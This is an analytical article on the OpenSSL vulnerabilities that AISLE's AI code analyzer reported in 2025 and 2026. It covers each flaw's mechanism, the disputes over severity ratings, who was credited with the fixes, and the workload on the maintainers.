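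The flaw would have mattered more if it had gone unfixed for another year. OpenSSL 4.0, released in April 2026, added support for SM2 signatures in TLS, according to the release notes reproduced in Adaptiva's *Patches for OpenSSL x86 EXE*. Servers could then have used the faulty routine without a custom provider.

*SM2* (Mráz, 2025) records OpenSSL's fix, which changes three lines. FreeBSD's version of the patch shows that the fix leaves the arithmetic unchanged and makes the library call its general constant-time routines instead of the fast ones written for SM2. The note with the patch credits Fort with reporting the issue "and a proposed fix". OpenSSL's advisory names Fort as the only developer of the fix. In this case the advisory gives more credit than the company claimed, since Fort wrote that OpenSSL had adopted AISLE's approach.

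### CVE-2025-9232: a string without an end

OpenSSL includes a small HTTP client that programs can use for tasks such as checking whether a certificate is still valid. Some networks send web traffic through an intermediary called a proxy, and a user can list hosts that should be reached without it in a setting named `no_proxy`. Before connecting, the client looks for the host's address in that list. An IPv6 address (the newer, longer kind) appears in square brackets in a URL, so the client first copies the address without them.

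In C, a zero byte marks the end of a string. The function that searches the list reads until it reaches a zero byte, but the client didn't put one after the copied address, so the search could run past the end of the buffer.

This is a well-known mistake with the standard copying function `strncpy`. Calls to it look careful because it takes a maximum length, but it adds the final zero only if the text is shorter than that maximum, and here it never was. The program still worked if the memory after the address happened to contain a zero. The bug could also cause problems only when a user combined an IPv6 address with a `no_proxy` setting, which is unlikely to come up often in testing.

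This was the youngest of the three flaws. According to the advisory, updates introduced it into four older series, including in versions 3.0.16 and 3.1.8, and it was in 3.4 and 3.5 from their first releases. Administrators who stayed on the 3.0 series and installed every update would therefore have acquired the flaw. The advisory lists no corrected version of 3.1, presumably because OpenSSL had stopped supporting that series.

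The worst outcome was a crash, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9232* rules out leaked data and code execution. An attacker would also need to control the URL that the application passed to the client. OpenSSL considered this unlikely where it uses the client itself, for example to check certificates.

The sources agree that Fort wrote the fix, which adds one line. OpenSSL names Fort in the advisory, and Fort wrote that the project used AISLE's patch directly. *use_proxy(): Add missing terminating NUL byte* (Mráz, 2025) credits Fort with the report and a proposed fix.

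### How much three findings can show

The three flaws have little in common. One is an arithmetic error in code for a message format, another is a calculation in the SM2 signature algorithm that gives the correct result but leaks information through its running time, and the third is a missing byte in a web client. The affected code was between one and fifteen years old. A tool that only looked for bad length checks would have missed the SM2 flaw, because that routine reads and writes only the memory it should. AISLE also found a fourth flaw, a double free, in code that OpenSSL had not yet released. This variety is good evidence that the analyzer could do more than match one familiar pattern.

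The three findings are weaker evidence that the analyzer could reason across a large codebase, because each fix is confined to one file. In the two memory flaws, the faulty line is close to the copying or searching that makes it dangerous, and a knowledgeable reader could confirm either flaw in minutes once shown the right place. Finding the SM2 flaw took more, since it meant connecting ordinary-looking arithmetic with the secrecy of the key and then taking measurements on the right kind of processor. This finding best demonstrates the analyzer's range, but it is also where the division of labour matters most, and AISLE hasn't said whether the analyzer or an employee took the measurements.

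Fort argued that the analyzer had found the flaws "systematically rather than through isolated lucky discoveries". Luck alone is a poor explanation for three accepted reports in ten days, when only one other OpenSSL vulnerability had a 2025 identifier by that October. But three discoveries are too few to predict well how many the next search would find. If discoveries occur at random around some average rate (a Poisson process), a count of three is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8 per search. None of the three was rated High, so in September 2025 nobody outside the company could tell whether the analyzer would find something more serious.

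Later reports cast doubt on whether the analyzer was "systematic" in the sense of searching thoroughly wherever it looked. In May 2026 two people, neither credited to AISLE, independently reported another out-of-bounds read in the same function that had contained the bad length check. OpenSSL (2026) published it in June as CVE-2026-9076 and rated it Low. The function enforced a minimum length based on the cipher's block size but did not check that the cipher worked in blocks. The flaw affected versions back to 1.0.2, so it was present when AISLE examined the function in August 2025.

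Agarwal (2026), in *OpenSSL ARM64 SM2 scalar multiplication timing side-channel (no CVE)*, described a second timing leak in the same source file as the first SM2 leak, in a loop that the 2025 fix had not changed. The second leak was smaller, and Agarwal did not demonstrate recovering a whole key. OpenSSL at first treated it as an ordinary bug, but in September 2026 published it as CVE-2026-54875, together with another timing flaw in SM2 signatures, CVE-2026-77696. Both were rated Low severity, according to a Japanese summary of the release by 面 (2026), *OpenSSLの脆弱性*.

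The analyzer probably missed these problems. AISLE may instead have noticed them and judged them too minor to report, but Baloo has said that the company also reports small bugs. OpenSSL's own developers missed them too when they edited both files in September 2025 to make the repairs.

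## The twelve vulnerabilities in the January 2026 release

AISLE reported the first of the twelve vulnerabilities nearly three weeks before OpenSSL published the company's first batch of three on 30 September 2025. It reported the other eleven by 8 January 2026, and OpenSSL published all twelve on 27 January.

Mráz's (2026) *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, sent that afternoon, described ten flaws. Less than half an hour later, Mráz sent *OpenSSL Security Advisory (corrected)*, which added the two flaws with 2026 identifiers. The table lists all twelve from the corrected version in order of report date.

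| CVE | Component | Consequence | OpenSSL severity | Reported | Reporters | Author of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-11187 | PKCS#12 integrity check | Crash, possibly code execution | Moderate | 11 Sept 2025 | Stanislav Fort; Petr Šimeček (follow-up, 21 Nov); Hamza of Metadust (independently, 14 Oct) | Tomáš Mráz |
| CVE-2025-66199 | TLS 1.3 certificate compression | Memory exhaustion | Low | 8 Nov 2025 | Tomas Dulka, Fort | Dulka, Fort |
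| CVE-2025-68160 | Line-buffering filter | Memory corruption, usually a crash | Low | 1 Dec 2025 | Šimeček, Fort | Fort, Neil Horman |
| CVE-2025-15468 | Cipher lookup in QUIC | Crash | Low | 13 Dec 2025 | Fort | Fort |
| CVE-2025-15469 | `openssl dgst` command | End of a large file left unsigned | Low | 13 Dec 2025 | Fort | Viktor Dukhovni |
| CVE-2025-15467 | CMS encrypted messages | Crash, possibly remote code execution | High | 14 Dec 2025 | Fort | Igor Ustinov |
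| CVE-2025-69418 | OCB encryption mode | Last bytes left unencrypted and unprotected | Low | 16 Dec 2025 | Fort | Fort |
| CVE-2025-69419 | PKCS#12 key labels | Memory corruption | Low | 16 Dec 2025 | Fort | Norbert Pócs |
| CVE-2025-69420 | Timestamp verification | Crash | Low | 16 Dec 2025 | Luigino Camastra | Bob Beck |
| CVE-2025-69421 | PKCS#12 decryption | Crash | Low | 21 Dec 2025 | Camastra | Camastra |
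| CVE-2026-22795 | PKCS#12 parsing | Crash | Low | 8 Jan 2026 | Camastra | Beck |
| CVE-2026-22796 | PKCS#7 signature verification | Crash | Low | 8 Jan 2026 | Camastra | Beck |

Fort, Šimeček, Dulka and Camastra worked for AISLE, and between them they wrote or co-wrote five of the fixes. OpenSSL received seven of the twelve reports during a nine-day period in December.

Seven of the flaws are in code that reads files or messages in a standard format, and four of those are in PKCS#12. None of the twelve affects OpenSSL's FIPS modules, which are tested separately for use by the US government and contain most of the core cryptography. AISLE's January findings are therefore mostly in the surrounding code, which handles the formats, protocols and tools for using cryptography. The main exception is the flaw in OCB, an encryption mode that the US standards don't approve.

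### CVE-2025-15467: no length check, and no key needed

AuthEnvelopedData, one of the encrypted message types in CMS, uses ciphers such as AES-GCM that hide the content and let the recipient detect tampering. The sender's program calculates a short tag from the message and the key. The recipient's program repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

Each message also comes with an initialization vector (IV), a value that makes two encryptions of the same text look different. The IV isn't secret, and the recipient's program has to read it before it can decrypt the message or check the tag. OpenSSL copied the IV into a fixed-size buffer on the stack without checking that it would fit. If the IV was too long, the excess overwrote whatever came next in memory.

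The tag can't prevent this, because the program checks it only after the damage has happened. An attacker therefore needs no key or password, only a way to get a message to a program that will try to open it. The result could be a crash or, at worst, remote code execution.

The CMS flaw that AISLE reported in August 2025 let a program write at most 4 bytes too far. OpenSSL gave no such limit for this one and called it "a severe risk".

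Programs that open encrypted messages from strangers were the most exposed. Frichette's *OpenSSL January 2026 Security Update* (2026), an analysis for the monitoring company Datadog, gives the example of email gateways that decrypt incoming mail. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15467* adds Kerberos, a login system for company networks, when it uses the PKINIT plug-in for logging in with certificates. Frichette says a web server that uses OpenSSL only for TLS connections was probably safe because it never reads such messages.

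The advisory warned about programs that read "untrusted CMS or PKCS#7 content", but OpenSSL has separate sets of functions for the two formats. The day after the release, Demi Marie Obenour asked on a public security mailing list whether a program that used only the PKCS#7 functions was affected. Mráz replied that it wasn't.

OpenSSL listed only five series as affected, 3.0 and 3.3 to 3.6, because it had analysed only those it still supported. Users of 3.1 and 3.2 might have concluded that they were safe. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) later extended its range of affected versions to cover both, according to the change history in its entry *CVE-2025-15467*. Red Hat also issued a fix for a product based on OpenSSL 3.2.2.

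The same history lists many Siemens products, including building-management software and industrial routers, and marks every version of many of them as affected. Such equipment is harder to update than a server, and Frichette warned that embedded systems sometimes lack the protections that make code execution difficult. Siemens's list doesn't show whether its products have those protections or whether they ever open CMS messages from outside.

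### High, 8.8 or 9.8

OpenSSL's advisory gives reasons for most of its twelve ratings but not for this one. The flaw presumably fell short of Critical because few programs open CMS messages from untrusted senders. Frichette described it as the first flaw with possible remote code execution to be rated High since CVE-2022-3602, which OpenSSL published in November 2022.

AISLE has said that NIST scored the flaw 9.8, but the score appears to have come from CISA. In January, the German technology site heise attributed the higher assessment to CISA. Red Hat's page shows 9.8 from both Red Hat itself and the central CVE record, and no score from NIST. The NVD also displays scores from other bodies, which may have caused the confusion.

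CISA has since lowered its score to 8.8, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), last updated on 20 March. OSV's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, still listed 8.8 in November.

The two scores differ only on whether the victim has to do something, such as open an email. Either can be right, because an email gateway decrypts messages automatically, while a mail program on a laptop may decrypt a message only when the user opens it.

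Red Hat gave the flaw a score of 9.8 but rated it Important, the second-highest of its four severity levels. The company builds OpenSSL with stack protection, which places a known value in front of the return address and stops the program if that value has changed. An overflow then usually causes a crash instead of letting an attacker take control. The rating is therefore more informative than the score for people who run Red Hat's systems, but neither applies directly to a device whose manufacturer built OpenSSL without that protection.

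In June 2026 Mráz revised OpenSSL's security policy to warn that outside CVSS scores "might severely differ" from the project's own ratings. His note on the change doesn't mention CVE-2025-15467, although the argument over its score was the obvious recent example.

### The February correction, and whether anyone has used the flaw

On 10 February 2026, Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix, a German embedded Linux company, told OpenSSL that its description of the flaw was too narrow. The same overflow could happen with EnvelopedData, an older type of encrypted CMS message. OpenSSL changed the text two weeks later, and Mráz (2026) announced the change in *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)*.

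The severity and the patched versions stayed the same, so anyone who had updated in January did not need to do anything else. The correction mattered to people who had read the original advisory, concluded that their software accepted only the older type of message, and put off the update.

AISLE found the faulty code and OpenSSL's developers repaired it, but neither had worked out every way to reach it. EnvelopedData has no integrity check of its own, which perhaps made it an unlikely place to look for a flaw in the handling of tamper-detecting ciphers. Lübbe reported the omission two weeks after the advisory made the flaw public.

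Public exploit code exists. Fort wrote in February that people had "quickly developed" exploits online. CISA's entry in the CVE record links to one example and, as of 19 March 2026, lists the state of exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept). CISA uses "active" when it knows of real attacks. A proof of concept may only crash a program, so the "poc" label doesn't establish that anyone has achieved code execution.

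There is no public record of attacks on these vulnerabilities. Heartbleed is the only OpenSSL flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, according to stack.watch's *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library*. The list includes only attacks that somebody noticed and CISA confirmed, so a mail gateway that crashed once and restarted would probably not lead to an entry.

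### CVE-2025-11187: the Moderate flaw that two parties found

CVE-2025-11187 is also a stack buffer overflow that might allow code execution. It got a lower rating mainly because fewer programs would read the kind of hostile file involved.

A PKCS#12 file normally contains a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that depends on the file's password. A program recalculates the MAC to check whether anyone has altered the file. OpenSSL 3.4 added support for a newer method called PBMAC1, in which the program first derives a key from the password. The file specifies the key's length. OpenSSL set aside 64 bytes for the key but didn't check that the specified length was 64 or less.

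The same code also used a salt, a random value that the file supplies for the calculation, without first checking that it was of the right type. OpenSSL could therefore read from an invalid or empty memory address.

As with the CMS flaw, the overflow happens while the program is preparing to verify the data. The advisory justifies the Moderate rating by pointing out that few programs accept PKCS#12 files from strangers, since the files usually hold private keys, which people create themselves or get from a source they trust.

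Obenour doubted this. Customers of an online service may find it easier to upload a key and certificate together than to get a certificate signed in the usual way. Developers may also assume that the format's own encryption and integrity check protect them from a bad file. Mráz answered that the practice was "still uncommon enough" for a Moderate rating. Neither had figures, which would be hard to get because OpenSSL cannot observe what its users' programs accept.

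CISA scored the flaw 6.1, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-11187* (2026), an entry in a European vulnerability database. That score is for an attacker who already has an account on the victim's machine and a victim who opens the file. It wouldn't apply to the upload form Obenour had in mind, which an attacker could reach over the internet. CISA recorded a public proof of concept for this flaw too. Frichette considered it very unlikely that anyone could use the flaw to do more than crash a program.

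This is the only one of the twelve that somebody outside AISLE also reported. Fort sent the first report on 11 September 2025. Hamza, a researcher at Metadust, reported it independently on 14 October. Fort and Šimeček sent a follow-up on 21 November. OpenSSL hasn't published which of the two missing checks each report covered.

AISLE's claim to have been first is sound. Its report came 33 days before Hamza's, and GCVE lists 30 September as the date OpenSSL reserved the identifier, two weeks before OpenSSL heard from Metadust. OpenSSL's vulnerability list credits all three people as finders.

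In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, a post from the day of the release, Fort congratulated Hamza on "representing humanity in this virtuous race". The advisory doesn't record how Hamza found the flaw or whether AI was involved. The second report still shows that somebody else could find at least one of AISLE's twelve flaws at about the same time, so that flaw might not have stayed hidden for long without the analyzer. There is no such evidence for the other eleven, but most of them were fixed within about two months, after which nobody else could have reported them.

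### The ten Low-severity flaws

Most of the ten remaining flaws are useful mainly for denial-of-service attacks, which is how Heise summarised all ten. Two of them instead leave part of a user's data unprotected.

Five of the ten can only make a program crash. CVE-2025-69420, for example, is in the code that verifies timestamp responses, which are signed statements from a timestamping service that a document existed at a certain time. These responses use a notation called ASN.1, in which each value has a label giving its type. OpenSSL stores such a value in a slot that can hold any of several types, so code must check the label before using the contents. The timestamp code assumed that one value was always a sequence (a list of other values). If it was another type, the code would treat unrelated data as a memory address, which could crash the program.

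OpenSSL rated this flaw Low because few people use the timestamp protocol and the worst outcome is a crash. Obenour asked whether the program might return whatever it had read from the wrong address, which would turn a crash into a leak. Mráz didn't think anyone could exploit it that way.

The PKCS#12 code (CVE-2026-22795) and the code that verifies PKCS#7 signatures (CVE-2026-22796) were missing the same kind of check. The salt in CVE-2025-11187 is a fourth case. Camastra reported the timestamp flaw on 16 December and the PKCS#12 and PKCS#7 flaws together on 8 January. AISLE may have searched for more examples after finding the first, though it hasn't said so. Either way, four of the twelve findings involve the same mistake, so there are fewer than twelve distinct kinds of flaw. But OpenSSL's developers had made this mistake repeatedly without noticing, and a tool that recognises it in unrelated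 parts of the library saves them from finding each case separately.

The other two crashes are simpler. In CVE-2025-69421, the PKCS#12 code used a piece of data without checking that the file contained it. In CVE-2025-15468, a function that looks up a cipher by its number crashed if the connection used QUIC and the number was unknown. OpenSSL noted that few QUIC programs call that function.

Two memory-corruption flaws could make a program write outside its buffer. One of them, CVE-2025-69419, concerns the "friendly name", a human-readable label that a PKCS#12 file can give to a key. OpenSSL converts this label from the file's UTF-16 text encoding to UTF-8, using a helper function that takes the space left in the destination as an argument. OpenSSL instead passed it the amount of source text remaining. The helper could then fail and return the error code −1, which OpenSSL added to its running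 total of the text's length. If the total became negative, OpenSSL wrote the closing zero byte before the start of the buffer.

The advisory rates the flaw Low because an attacker needs the victim to open a malicious file and can then write only a single zero byte. Many programs read the whole file with a different function, which avoids the faulty code. Of the ten flaws rated Low, this one seems to have come closest to a higher rating. Frichette reports that it was rated medium until shortly before publication, and that Datadog's researchers investigated it for that reason. They concluded that code execution was unlikely.

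Obenour objected to the lower rating, citing a 2016 attack on Google's Chrome OS that started from a one-byte overflow. Mráz replied that the OpenSSL flaw was much more constrained. The advisory supports this, since the attacker can't choose the byte's value. Settling the matter would require someone to try and fail to build an attack, and no such attempt appears in the public record.

**Resource exhaustion.** TLS 1.3 lets one side send a compressed certificate along with its decompressed size. In CVE-2025-66199, OpenSSL reserved that much memory without first checking the size against the administrator's limit for certificates. Each connection could tie up about 22 MiB before it failed, so a thousand at once would take more than 21 GiB.

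Servers were exposed only if they asked visitors for certificates, which most public websites don't do. Programs connecting to a malicious server were also exposed. In both cases, OpenSSL had to include a compression library, and the two sides had to agree to use it. These conditions probably explain the Low rating, though the advisory doesn't give a reason for it. Administrators could also turn off the feature without updating. The advisory offers no workaround for most of the other eleven flaws.

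CVE-2025-15469 affects the command `openssl dgst`, which can sign a file so that recipients can tell whether it has changed. Some signature algorithms, including Ed25519 and the newer ML-DSA, need the whole file at once, so for these the command reads the file into a 16 MB buffer. If the file was larger, the command signed only the first 16 MB and reported success, when it should have reported an error. Somebody could then alter the last 4 MB of a 20 MB file, and a recipient who checked the signature with the same command would not detect the change.

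A recipient who used the library's functions would get a failed check, because those functions read the entire file. OpenSSL points out that the flaw affects only the command-line tool, which is one of its standard grounds for a Low rating. The flaw also affects Ed25519, which is widely used and isn't designed to withstand quantum computers, so AISLE's description of it as a bug in post-quantum signatures is too narrow.

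CVE-2025-69418 left data unencrypted. OCB encrypts a message in 16-byte blocks and protects it against tampering. On processors with special instructions for encryption, OpenSSL's low-level OCB functions processed the complete blocks but didn't advance their position in the message, so they then processed the beginning again instead of the last few bytes. In a 100-byte message, the six complete blocks make up 96 bytes, so the last 4 would stay readable and the authentication tag wouldn't cover them.

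Very few programs were likely to run into this. TLS doesn't use OCB, and most developers use OpenSSL's higher-level functions, which pass the complete blocks and the remainder separately and so avoid the mistake. OpenSSL gave both facts as reasons for the Low rating.

These two flaws are more useful for judging the analyzer than their ratings suggest. Fort has noted that OpenSSL has been through millions of processor-hours of fuzzing, automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and waits for it to crash. A command that reports success after signing part of a file doesn't crash. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to compare what the code does with what the command is supposed to do. OpenSSL's documentation described the correct behaviour, so the analyzer may have had something to compare the code with.

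### How old the flaws were

AISLE's announcement says that the twelve included "issues dating back to 1998" and uses their age to argue that manual review has serious limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026) repeated the date, but neither source says which flaws are that old. According to Fort, three date from 1998 to 2000, and one of them, CVE-2026-22796, came from SSLeay, the library by Eric Young that OpenSSL grew out of.

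The affected versions in OpenSSL's list of vulnerabilities provide a partial check on when a flaw was introduced. If a flaw is in one release series but not the previous one, it must have entered the code after the two split.

| Oldest series listed as affected | First release of that series | Flaws | Could the flaw date from 1998 to 2000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.2 | January 2015 | CVE-2025-68160, CVE-2025-69421, CVE-2026-22796 | Yes |
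| 1.1.1 | September 2018 | CVE-2025-69418, CVE-2025-69419, CVE-2025-69420, CVE-2026-22795 | No, 1.0.2 is unaffected |
| 3.0 | September 2021 | CVE-2025-15467 | No, 1.1.1 is unaffected |
| 3.3 | April 2024 | CVE-2025-15468, CVE-2025-66199 | No, 3.0 is unaffected |
| 3.4 | October 2024 | CVE-2025-11187 | No, 3.3 is unaffected |
| 3.5 | April 2025 | CVE-2025-15469 | No, 3.4 is unaffected |

The two flaws in the 3.3 row may be slightly older than the table implies, because OpenSSL didn't analyse 3.2. OpenSSL does say the QUIC flaw was introduced in 3.2, in November 2023.

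Exactly three flaws affect 1.0.2, the oldest series OpenSSL still maintains. Fort also counts three, and if Fort is right, these must be the same ones. OpenSSL's list goes back only to 2015, so it can't confirm more than that.

CVE-2025-68160 dates from 20 September 2000 at the earliest, when Levitte (2000), an OpenSSL developer, added the filter that contains it. The filter collects text until it has a complete line, then writes the line in one go. Levitte added it to solve a problem on VMS, an operating system from the 1970s, where each separate write could end up as a separate record in a file. The flaw may be newer than the filter if a later change introduced it.

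Most users had the filter for only part of those 25 years. OpenSSL began including it on every system in March 2016, noting that only VMS still used it. OpenSSL's own programs still use it mainly on VMS. The bug is rated Low because an attack would require another developer's program to use the filter deliberately, in unusual circumstances, and with text that an attacker could influence.

The 1998 date probably comes from CVE-2026-22796, because OpenSSL took over SSLeay's code that year. The only evidence that the flaw originated in SSLeay is Fort's statement, though the claim is plausible and anyone with the old source code could check it. The third flaw, CVE-2025-69421, falls into Fort's range by elimination, but Fort hasn't named it or given a year for it.

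The High-severity flaw, CVE-2025-15467, first appeared in a full release in September 2021, a little over four years before Fort reported it. Debian's *CVE-2025-15467* marks version 1.1.1 as unaffected, with the remark "Vulnerable code introduced later". A reader could mistakenly date the flaw to 1998 after seeing that year in the same article as "12 vulnerabilities" and "remote code execution". The Moderate flaw was less than a year old at the time.

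The flaws' ages therefore support AISLE's argument less well than the announcement suggests. At most three of the twelve survived for 25 years, and at least two of those were in code that few people had reason to read: a filter for VMS, and a set of PKCS#7 functions that OpenSSL calls "legacy" and advises developers to replace. The more serious flaws were in newer code, written after Heartbleed, when OpenSSL was paying developers and required them to review one another's changes. Because these flaws got through that review, they are stronger evidence of the limits of manual review than a bug from 1998.

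## From report to fix: the work of AISLE and the maintainers

Reporting a flaw protects users only after someone fixes the code and they install the new version. AISLE's employees and OpenSSL's maintainers divided the work of turning reports into fixes. The public record is fairly clear about who wrote each fix but incomplete on the other steps.

### From a finding to a repaired library

An engineer first tries to reproduce the fault on a separate machine, to filter out findings that seem convincing but can't be reproduced. In a comment on *AISLE discovered three new OpenSSL vulnerabilities*, a 2025 forum post, Fort wrote that AISLE's staff had manually verified the September findings before disclosing them. OpenSSL's developers then validated the findings themselves, using the steps in AISLE's reports.

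The engineer also has to find the underlying mistake, which may be some distance from where the program fails. For CVE-2025-69419, the flaw in PKCS#12 key labels, a patch that only blocked the stray zero byte would probably leave some labels garbled, because OpenSSL would still pass the wrong size to its helper function. AISLE says its reports included a root cause analysis.

Next, someone writes a patch and someone else reviews it. Fort says a patch for OpenSSL must follow the project's coding conventions, cover every affected branch, break nothing that worked before and satisfy "extremely judicious maintainers". *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* says people at both AISLE and OpenSSL reviewed the five January patches that came from AISLE.

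Porting the fix to older branches multiplies the work. Mráz's January advisory lists two to seven affected release series for each of the twelve flaws, which adds up to 63 repairs if each flaw is counted once per series. Many of these were probably the same few lines applied again, but somebody still had to check that they fitted code written up to a decade apart. The advisory names the author of each fix but not who ported it. Fort credits the maintainers with coordinating the September releases across branches, so they probably did most of the porting.

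A regression test is a small program that fails on the old code and passes on the new, so nobody can reintroduce the flaw unnoticed. In its posts about its OpenSSL findings, AISLE doesn't say who wrote any such tests. The three September fixes each changed a single library file, so any tests for them must have come separately. Some flaws are also awkward to test for. For example, the SM2 code produced correct signatures before and after the fix, which changed only its timing.

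Finally, the makers of operating systems have to build and distribute the new version. Ubuntu published patches for seven of its releases, going back to 2014, on the same day that OpenSSL published its fixes for the September flaws. OpenSSL's developers also handled coordination with these companies.

### Ten fixes for twenty CVEs

In April 2026 Fort wrote that AISLE had discovered 20 OpenSSL CVEs and that its platform had generated the accepted fixes for 10 of them. Fort considered the fixes more important than the total, because most vulnerability research ends with the report. Readers can check the number of fixes against the "fix developed by" lines in the September, January and April advisories.

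| Release | CVEs AISLE counts as its own | Fix credited to AISLE employees only | Credit shared with an OpenSSL developer | Fix credited to OpenSSL developers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| January 2026 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| April 2026 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The total is ten if shared credits count in full, or nine if they count as half. Viktor Dukhovni shares the credit for the length check in password-protected CMS messages, and Neil Horman shares the credit for the line-buffering filter.

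A stricter reader could leave out both, along with the SM2 timing flaw, where Fort wrote only that OpenSSL had adopted AISLE's approach. That leaves seven fixes that the advisories credit to AISLE alone and that the company describes as its own work. Fort said the maintainers took some patches with "minor adaptation", so ten is a reasonable count, though the most generous one.

Eight of AISLE's ten fixes are for vulnerabilities rated Low. OpenSSL's developers wrote the fixes for the High-severity flaw, CVE-2025-15467, and for January's Moderate one. One of them, Bob Beck, also fixed all three of the January flaws rated Low in which OpenSSL used a value without checking its type. It makes sense to give a recurring mistake to one person who can look for more examples.

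The share of fixes that came from AISLE fell from three out of three to five out of twelve, then two out of five. Its patches did not necessarily get worse. Other people had already reported two of the April flaws to OpenSSL when AISLE reported them on 30 March, eight days before the release. Horman, who fixed both, may have finished the fixes by then.

For the January flaws, a ready-made patch apparently didn't get the repair to users any sooner. The median time from AISLE's report to publication was 45 days for the five flaws with a fix from AISLE and 42 days for the other seven. The coordinated release probably explains this, since the first fix to be ready had to wait for the last. The slowest case was CVE-2025-11187, at 138 days, though AISLE sent a follow-up report on it after 71 days. A patch may still have saved the maintainers work, but these dates don't measure that.

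The credits also raise a legal question because they name people, whereas Fort says the AI system generated the patches. OpenSSL (2026) explained in its AI policy of 18 June 2026 that its contributor agreement had assumed that the contributor is the author of the code and can license its copyright. But in most countries, only work by a human author can be copyrighted. OpenSSL wrote the policy because it was receiving more pull requests that seemed at least partly AI-generated. All ten of AISLE's fixes predate the policy.

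### What the maintainers said about the reports

When OpenSSL published the January vulnerabilities, Mráz said, "We appreciate the high quality of the reports". Matt Caswell, executive director of the OpenSSL Foundation, praised AISLE's responsible disclosure and "the quality of their engagement across these issues". Both statements appear in AISLE's announcement.

The two men are the best judges available because they had to read the reports and deal with any errors in them. Mráz also explicitly said that AISLE had disclosed all twelve issues. But the remarks are short and courteous, and companies choose which quotations to print. Neither man said how many of AISLE's reports OpenSSL had rejected, or how AISLE's reports compared with those of other good researchers.

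### Flaws fixed before any release

A flaw in code that OpenSSL has not yet released normally gets no CVE, because no user has installed that code. AISLE found several such flaws. One was a double free in the code for OCSP, the Online Certificate Status Protocol, which lets a program check whether a certificate's issuer has revoked it. Fort says AISLE detected the flaw in pull request 28300 and that the maintainers merged a fix before the flaw could ship. The commit message credits Fort with reporting the issue "and a proposed fix".

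AISLE's January announcement gives the number of such findings as six. Fort's own post from the same day lists four, with the number of a pull request for each:

- The OCSP double free (28300).
- A mistake in copying the label used by OAEP, a method of preparing data for RSA encryption. Freeing the copy could lead to a use-after-free or a double free (29707).
- A crash in functions that send or receive several network messages at once, if a program used an older kind of callback with them (29395).
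- A failure by the command `openssl req` to always set proper permissions on a file containing a new private key, so that other users of the same computer might have been able to read it (29397).

The remaining two may be in OpenSSL's history under Fort's name or a colleague's, but neither post identifies them. It is also uncertain how many of the six would have become CVEs. OpenSSL has published flaws like the double frees as vulnerabilities, but the callback crash might have been treated as an ordinary bug.

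AISLE's early checking caught one double free in the OCSP code before release, but not another, CVE-2026-35188, which shipped in both OpenSSL 3.6 and 4.0. This flaw was in code that checks an OCSP response supplied by a server, and OpenSSL rated it Moderate. According to Red Hat's *Bug 2481886 (CVE-2026-35188)*, Wang Kenaz of the University of Illinois reported it on 17 March 2026, followed independently by Guido Vranken of AISLE on 26 March and Aaron Grattafiori of Nvidia on 30 March.

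### The analyzer on pull requests

AISLE made the 2025 catches by searching OpenSSL's development code itself. After the January release, the OpenSSL Foundation began using the analyzer internally, according to AISLE's customer story. Maintainers call it by tagging @aisle-analyzer, and AISLE advertises results within minutes. AISLE describes the bot as dormant until called, so it examines only the changes that maintainers tag it on and could miss one that looks too simple to need a review.

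Fort describes one review of a contributor's proposal to add a cipher that both encrypts a message and detects tampering. Mráz called the analyzer, which listed six potential issues. One was an out-of-bounds write caused by a missing check on a buffer's size. Another was an inconsistency in the settings that decide whether the code goes into a particular build. An OpenSSL team member replied, "I'm impressed by this catch!", and another thought the same point should be extended to all of OpenSSL's ciphers of this type. Fort doesn't give the maintainers' verdict on the other issues, so we can't tell from this example how often the analyzer's comments are right.

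Two more examples come from AISLE's customer story. In one, Caswell discusses a fix the analyzer had proposed, which involved testing against a known-good version of the code. In the other, Mráz calls a recommendation valid but considers a different solution, which is the closest AISLE's published examples come to a rejection. Code reviewers commonly agree that a problem exists but prefer a different fix. The advisories show a similar pattern, as OpenSSL accepted all of the January findings but wrote most of the fixes itself.

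As the seller, AISLE has an obvious reason to choose flattering examples. The discussions are public, so an outsider could count how many of all the account's comments over a few months led to a change. That would be a much better measure than AISLE's three examples.

### OpenSSL as a user of the product

The OpenSSL Foundation's *Our Supporters* lists AISLE among its "in-kind supporters", which give goods or services instead of money, for providing access to the analyzer. Others on the list provide another code-analysis tool, computers for testing, and backup storage. In return, AISLE gets a well-known user to cite in its marketing. Fort wrote in February that being on this list "matters more to us than any CVE count".

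In the customer story, Mráz calls the analyzer "a very fast colleague" and Caswell says it has increased confidence in the code OpenSSL ships. Their organisation receives the product as a donation, but they also work with it regularly and would presumably stop using it if it wasted their time. AISLE adds that OpenSSL now repairs flaws faster without hiring more people, but gives no before-and-after figures.

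The relationship is less of a reason to doubt the CVEs. OpenSSL had accepted the fifteen vulnerabilities from September and January before it adopted the product. Accepting a flaw creates work for the maintainers and publicly records a mistake in their code, so a free tool seems a weak motive for leniency. The advisories also credit AISLE's competitors and independent researchers in the same way.

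### Seventy reports a month

Others were also sending reports to OpenSSL. In an opinion article, *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* (2 October 2026), Caswell wrote that OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and by then was getting as many as 70. The OpenSSL Foundation has an engineering staff of seven, according to AISLE's customer story, although the separate OpenSSL Corporation shares responsibility for the library.

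In the twelve months before the article, OpenSSL received a little over 400 vulnerability reports, of which 43 resulted in a published CVE:

Yield = 43 ÷ 400 ≈ 11%

OpenSSL's developers therefore had to assess about nine reports for every CVE they published. Some of the other eight may have been valid, since Caswell notes that a report may describe something the team already knows about, or a real defect with little effect on security.

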